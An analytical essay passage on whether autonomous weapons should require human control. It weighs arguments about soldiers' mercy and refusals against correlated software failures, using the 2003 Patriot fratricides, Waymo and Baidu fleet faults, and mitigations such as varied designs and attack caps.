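In *Programmed to Obey*, the law professors Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky assume that autonomous weapons could follow the laws of war better than soldiers, but still oppose the weapons. They start from the fact that these laws permit soldiers to kill certain people but never require it. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, once saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him, but saw him as a fellow creature and didn't feel like shooting.

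Many writers treat such stories as evidence for the value of compassion. Shany and Shereshevsky put more weight on the choice itself, even when a soldier holds fire on a whim. They think the freedom to step outside their role helps soldiers keep their humanity and gives their targets hope of surviving. With an autonomous weapon, nobody can change their mind at the last moment. A machine might also use all the force the law allows against every lawful target, which would make war more destructive.

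They require that a person be able to intervene at some point during the attack. Approval and supervision meet this condition, but limits set in advance do not, so their requirement is stricter than Heyns's about when control must happen. It is less strict about the quality of that control, because they consider the formal ability to choose sufficient even if the person usually defers to a machine. On that view, the reported 20-second checks of Lavender's targets would preserve the freedom they value, even though the checks apparently spared very few people. Their principle is therefore a poor guide to saving lives, though they don't propose it for that purpose.

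They also accept that autonomous weapons could reduce suffering so dramatically that this would outweigh the loss of choice, and they suggest that a state should have to make this case when it reviews a new weapon's legality. They don't say how large the reduction must be. Someone could accept their argument and favour a machine that killed 90 per cent fewer civilians, but reject one that killed 1 per cent fewer.

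### Deaths caused by the principle, and lives saved by refusals

Someone who judges the rule by its results can answer that people will die because of this principle. If soldiers mistakenly kill a family that a machine would have spared, the survivors will take no comfort in knowing that a human made the decision. The team in Kabul had eight hours to deliberate and still killed ten civilians. A villager who knew that soldiers were twice as likely as machines to kill her by mistake would probably choose the machines, and it would be strange to overrule her for the sake of human dignity.

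Heyns replies that societies already refuse some measures that would save lives, such as torture and unlimited surveillance. But a ban on torture spares the victim from torture, whereas a lawful target may die whether a soldier or a machine decides. Surveillance is a closer comparison, because a society that limits it accepts some extra danger to protect privacy. But unlike that society's citizens, who can vote on the danger they face, civilians in another country can't vote on the rules for the weapons that may kill them.

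The better rejoinder is that soldiers' refusals to shoot save lives too, and that *outperform*, as defined earlier, leaves out most of these lives. The definition covers only people who should be spared, which excludes the man with the trousers. Suppose that in one campaign soldiers wrongly kill 50 civilians and kill 900 of the 1,000 enemy soldiers they have in their sights, sparing the other 100. Machines would wrongly kill only 20 civilians but would kill all 1,000 enemy soldiers. The machines would outperform the soldiers by 30 lives, but 1,020 people would die instead of 950. If the 100 spared men go on to kill fewer than 70 people, human control leads to fewer deaths overall.

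If the soldiers had let only 10 men go, the machines would have led to fewer deaths whatever those 10 did next. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often soldiers show such mercy. Later researchers found no good evidence for the American army historian S. L. A. Marshall's 1947 claim that no more than a quarter of infantrymen fired their weapons in battle. Fear would also explain many of the cases in which soldiers didn't fire. Heller objects that anyone who counts the times soldiers showed compassion must also count the times they murdered civilians.

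Designers could program some restraint, for example by telling a weapon to ignore soldiers who are unarmed or running away. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that this would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to do it. The man with the trousers would survive either way, but with the programmed weapon nobody would have chosen to spare him. That difference doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the number of deaths.

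Refusing unlawful orders may save many more people than sparing lawful targets. During the 1968 My Lai massacre in Vietnam, some American soldiers refused to shoot villagers, and the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the troops and a group of civilians and got the civilians out. A machine that strictly followed the law would not carry out such an order either, but the officers who gave the order might also control the machine's settings. A ruler who wants to massacre a crowd now needs many soldiers to obey, but with autonomous weapons might need only a few technicians. Gisel raises a similar fear about rights abusers having such weapons.

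Trials of a weapon's error rate would not measure the risk that a government uses it for a massacre that soldiers would refuse to carry out. Suppose a weapon saves 30 lives a year by making fewer mistakes, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance of such a massacre, killing 5,000 people. The expected loss is 50 lives a year, more than the weapon saves. Nobody can estimate that probability with much confidence, and soldiers have carried out many massacres. A government planning one would also ignore a rule on human control, so the rule would help only if it stopped companies and other states from making such weapons easy to get.

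## Many machines making the same mistake

Copies of an autonomous weapon usually run the same software, so hundreds of them could attack the wrong targets on the same day, even if a government never misuses them. This is a correlated failure, an error that many systems make because they share software, data or design. Supporters of human control argue that a machine that errs less often than soldiers may still be riskier, because an average error rate does not show this danger.

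### Two fleets with the same average

Suppose two fleets each have 1,000 weapons, and each weapon attacks one target. In the first fleet, each weapon has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target, independently of the others. In the second, there is a 1 per cent chance that a shared fault makes every weapon attack the wrong target.

| | Independent errors | Shared fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
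| Expected wrongful engagements | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of none | 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance of more than 20 | about 1 in 700 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of all 1,000 | practically zero | 1 in 100 |

When harm grows faster than the number of errors, two fleets with the same average number of errors can differ in expected deaths. Multiplying that average by a fixed number of deaths per error misses the difference. Suppose each wrongful engagement kills two people, and more than 50 such engagements in one day would start a war that kills 10,000. Each fleet's errors directly kill 20 people on average. The first fleet has practically no chance of making 50 errors in a day, but the second has a 1 per cent chance of starting the war, which adds 100 expected deaths.

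The harm from a shared fault also depends on how fast the fleet attacks and how fast people can stop it. If the second fleet attacks one target a day and someone investigates each attack before the next, they can ground the whole fleet after the first mistake. The shared fault then causes only 0.01 wrongful engagements on average, compared with ten from independent errors. But if the fleet attacks ten targets a minute and people take half an hour to notice the problem and stop the weapons, the fault causes 300 wrongful engagements whenever it appears.

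The 1 per cent figure also holds only if the fault appears by accident. If an enemy had a 10 per cent chance of discovering the fault and could then trigger it on a day of its choosing, the expected number of wrongful engagements would rise from 10 to 109.

### How much damage a weapon can do before someone stops it

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, assumes that an autonomous weapon works well under most conditions and asks how much damage it could do if it failed. The damage depends on the weapon's warhead, how many targets it can attack, how far it can travel, and how long a person would take to stop it.

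Scharre compares weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so a fault in its seeker endangers only what lies near that radar. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. With the same fault, it has much more time to find a wrong target, although it can hit only one. An autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it had fired them all. Scharre would then add up the possible damage from every weapon of that type in use, because they probably all share the same flaw.

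He argues that people tend to be "idiosyncratic". One soldier's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. He compares a person who approves each attack to a stock market's circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices fall too fast. American exchanges added such breakers after May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped push share prices down by nearly 10 per cent within minutes, but a war has no regulator to halt it.

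Having people on board doesn't prevent many machines from failing in the same way at once. When eight piloted American F-22 fighters first flew across the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft.

Scharre relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that rare failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. *Machine Failing* puts more blame on how militaries buy software, and its counterexample is a failure that could have been avoided. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence system had failed to intercept it because its software tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the flaw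 and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computers for so long without restarting them. The case also shows that a shared fault can stop weapons from firing as well as make them fire.

### The Patriot errors of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets and locked their radar onto a third.

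The first was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As it began to descend, a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the software identified these missiles partly by their flight path and the lack of a friendly radio reply. Its criteria covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough to include a descending jet. The Tornado's IFF equipment, which sends this reply, had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit displays didn't show. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

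The crew had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. They could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They approved the shot, and both men in the Tornado died. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

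Two days later, SpaceNews reported, a Patriot battery locked onto an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and destroyed its radar, but nobody died.

By then commanders had ordered Patriot batteries to stay on standby so they wouldn't fire automatically. According to Scharre, on 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of interference between radars. An operator switched the system from standby to "ready" to prepare for an attack. The battery was in automatic mode, which the operator had forgotten or never known, so it fired. Its missile hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

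US Central Command gave a somewhat different account. Its investigators found that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. In both accounts, several people acted on a false warning.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and almost certainly destroyed at least eight. None of the nine did damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days. If the software had misidentified one sortie in 1,000 as a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine real ones, and a crew that approved everything would have been wrong about four times out of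 five.

The board blamed IFF equipment that had already performed badly in exercises, poor sharing of information between air-defence systems, and largely automatic operation. It thought this automation would suit a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

These errors were only partly correlated. Up to 62 batteries were in the region, and any with the same software would have used the same broad criteria. But the Tornado error also required an aircraft to descend towards a battery without sending a valid IFF reply. If a wrong code had stopped hundreds of aircraft from sending valid IFF replies at once, the same criteria could have led to many more shootdowns.

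Scharre argues that a Patriot without any human control might have kept shooting down friendly aircraft, and that people prevented this by stepping in. That is plausible, but it was the order to put every battery on standby that limited the damage. Approving shots one by one had not saved the Tornado. The episode therefore supports keeping the ability to switch off a fleet more than it supports requiring approval for every shot. The F/A-18 error shows that even switching off works badly if crews don't know what will happen when they switch the system back on.

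### Faults across driverless fleets

Driverless taxis provide more recent evidence, since thousands of nearly identical machines operate at the same time and companies have to report safety defects. On 10 December 2025, Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* with NHTSA, which describes a fault in all 3,067 of its self-driving vehicles.

Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing lights sometimes drove on because the software classed them as being in the bus's way. Waymo noticed the first case on 22 September, found the cause in October and corrected the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

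Even a fleet with Waymo's excellent crash record can have the same dangerous fault in every vehicle. Waymo had time to correct its fault around school buses because each car met them only occasionally. It corrected the first cars 44 days after the first known error, but a drone fleet could attack every target it finds in one night.

Machines can also fail together because too many need a human check at once, as happened during San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut off about 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Stanford CIS that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog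 built up. Some cars stopped in the middle of junctions, and some blocked each other. Waymo suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and later updated the whole fleet.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the number of dark traffic lights. That may explain the traffic as a whole, but it doesn't explain why Waymo's own cars had to wait for answers.

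An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Ten workers who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 1,200 an hour, so they easily handle the usual 200. If a power cut raises the number to 1,500, then after an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. Staff numbers based on an ordinary day are far too low because the power cut makes requests that normally arrive at random come all at once. Operators who must approve each interception in a mass drone attack face the same kind of backlog.

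The phone network failed too. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), an earthquake or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stopped in the streets, unable to contact their remote staff. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in Wuhan, China, because of what the police called a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that passengers were stuck for hours but that the authorities knew of no injuries.

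If every gun around a city stopped at once like this, the next missile would get through.

### People can make the same mistake too

Critics of human control can answer that soldiers vary less than Scharre suggests. Soldiers share training, rules of engagement and intelligence, and one false warning can reach all of them. The F/A-18 case is an example, if Central Command was right that operators in three places made the same mistake.

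Suppose a false warning has a 1 per cent chance of reaching 1,000 crews, and each crew independently has a 60 per cent chance of believing it. If the warning comes, about 600 crews will attack. Differences in the crews' judgment save about 400 targets, but they don't prevent a mass error. To prevent one, most crews would have to doubt the warning, or a crew that doubted it would have to alert the others in time.

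Drivers also make the same mistakes as one another. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past when it would have done better to stay where it was. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) counts six vehicles that passed the bus while it was stopped, so five others made the same mistake. The investigation is still preliminary and doesn't explain the worker's answer.

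### Fixes, varied designs and limits on numbers

When many machines run the same software, one update can correct a fault in all of them. Waymo updated all its cars within 13 days, and nobody could retrain thousands of drivers that fast. But an earlier update had introduced the fault, and the correction didn't end the problem in Austin, where the school district had recorded 23 illegal passes by late January. Education Week (2026) reported that some of these came after the recall. At least one, on 12 January, involved a human error. In a war, jamming may also keep an update from reaching weapons already in the air.

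Trying each update on a few units first limits the damage from obvious faults but may miss rare ones. Waymo received its 12 citations over about 51 days, or one every four days across the fleet. At that rate, a trial group of 100 cars would have received its first citation after about four months, on average.

Using different designs reduces the risk of a total failure. Suppose a military replaces half of the 1,000 weapons with another design, which has its own 1 per cent chance of a fault that makes every weapon of that design fail. If the two faults are unrelated, the chance that all 1,000 fail falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The average number of failures stays at ten, but the chance that at least 500 fail doubles to about 2 per cent. Mixing designs therefore makes war less likely if 1,000 wrongful engagements would start one and 500 wouldn't, but more likely if 500 would be enough.

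A military could go further by putting both programs in every weapon and letting it fire only when they agree. The average would then fall to 0.1 wrongful engagements. But if each program also misses 5 per cent of real missiles, and they miss mostly different ones, the pair would miss nearly 10 per cent. The programs may also be less different than they look. If they were trained on the same images or depend on the same IFF signal, one disguise or broken transmitter can mislead both.

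Limiting the number of weapons limits the harm even from faults that nobody has foreseen. A fleet of 100 weapons can't make 1,000 wrongful attacks, though it also provides only a tenth of the benefit of a fleet of 1,000. China's regulators limited numbers after the Wuhan failure by stopping new robotaxi licences, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. A military could instead cap attacks, so that after 20 the whole fleet must wait until someone has checked the results. That would suit strike drones but would be dangerous for missile defence, because an enemy could use up the limit with 20 decoys and then send the real missiles.

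### When a human check helps

A person is most likely to catch a fault shared by many machines if they have information the machines lack. The crew that shot down the Tornado had little information besides the computer's classification and the missing IFF reply, so their approval mostly repeated the machine's mistake. With better links to headquarters, they could have learned about returning aircraft. Experiments on automation bias also suggest that people need an independent way to check a machine's answer.

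Two of Scharre's examples show what such information can be. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov knew something about how wars start that the system didn't take into account. But another officer might have passed the warning on, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done.

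In April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E was guiding a bomb towards the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the bomb's camera became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer guiding the bomb steered it into a field. The camera had given him evidence that the planners who supplied the coordinates did not have.

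One well-informed person may be enough to limit the harm when a fleet of weapons shares a fault. If a supervisor can see what the first few weapons have hit and can stop the rest, nobody has to approve each attack. This doesn't work with weapons like the Harpy, which operators may be unable to recall after launch. Their last chance to catch a fault is before launch, when nobody has yet seen what the weapons will attack.
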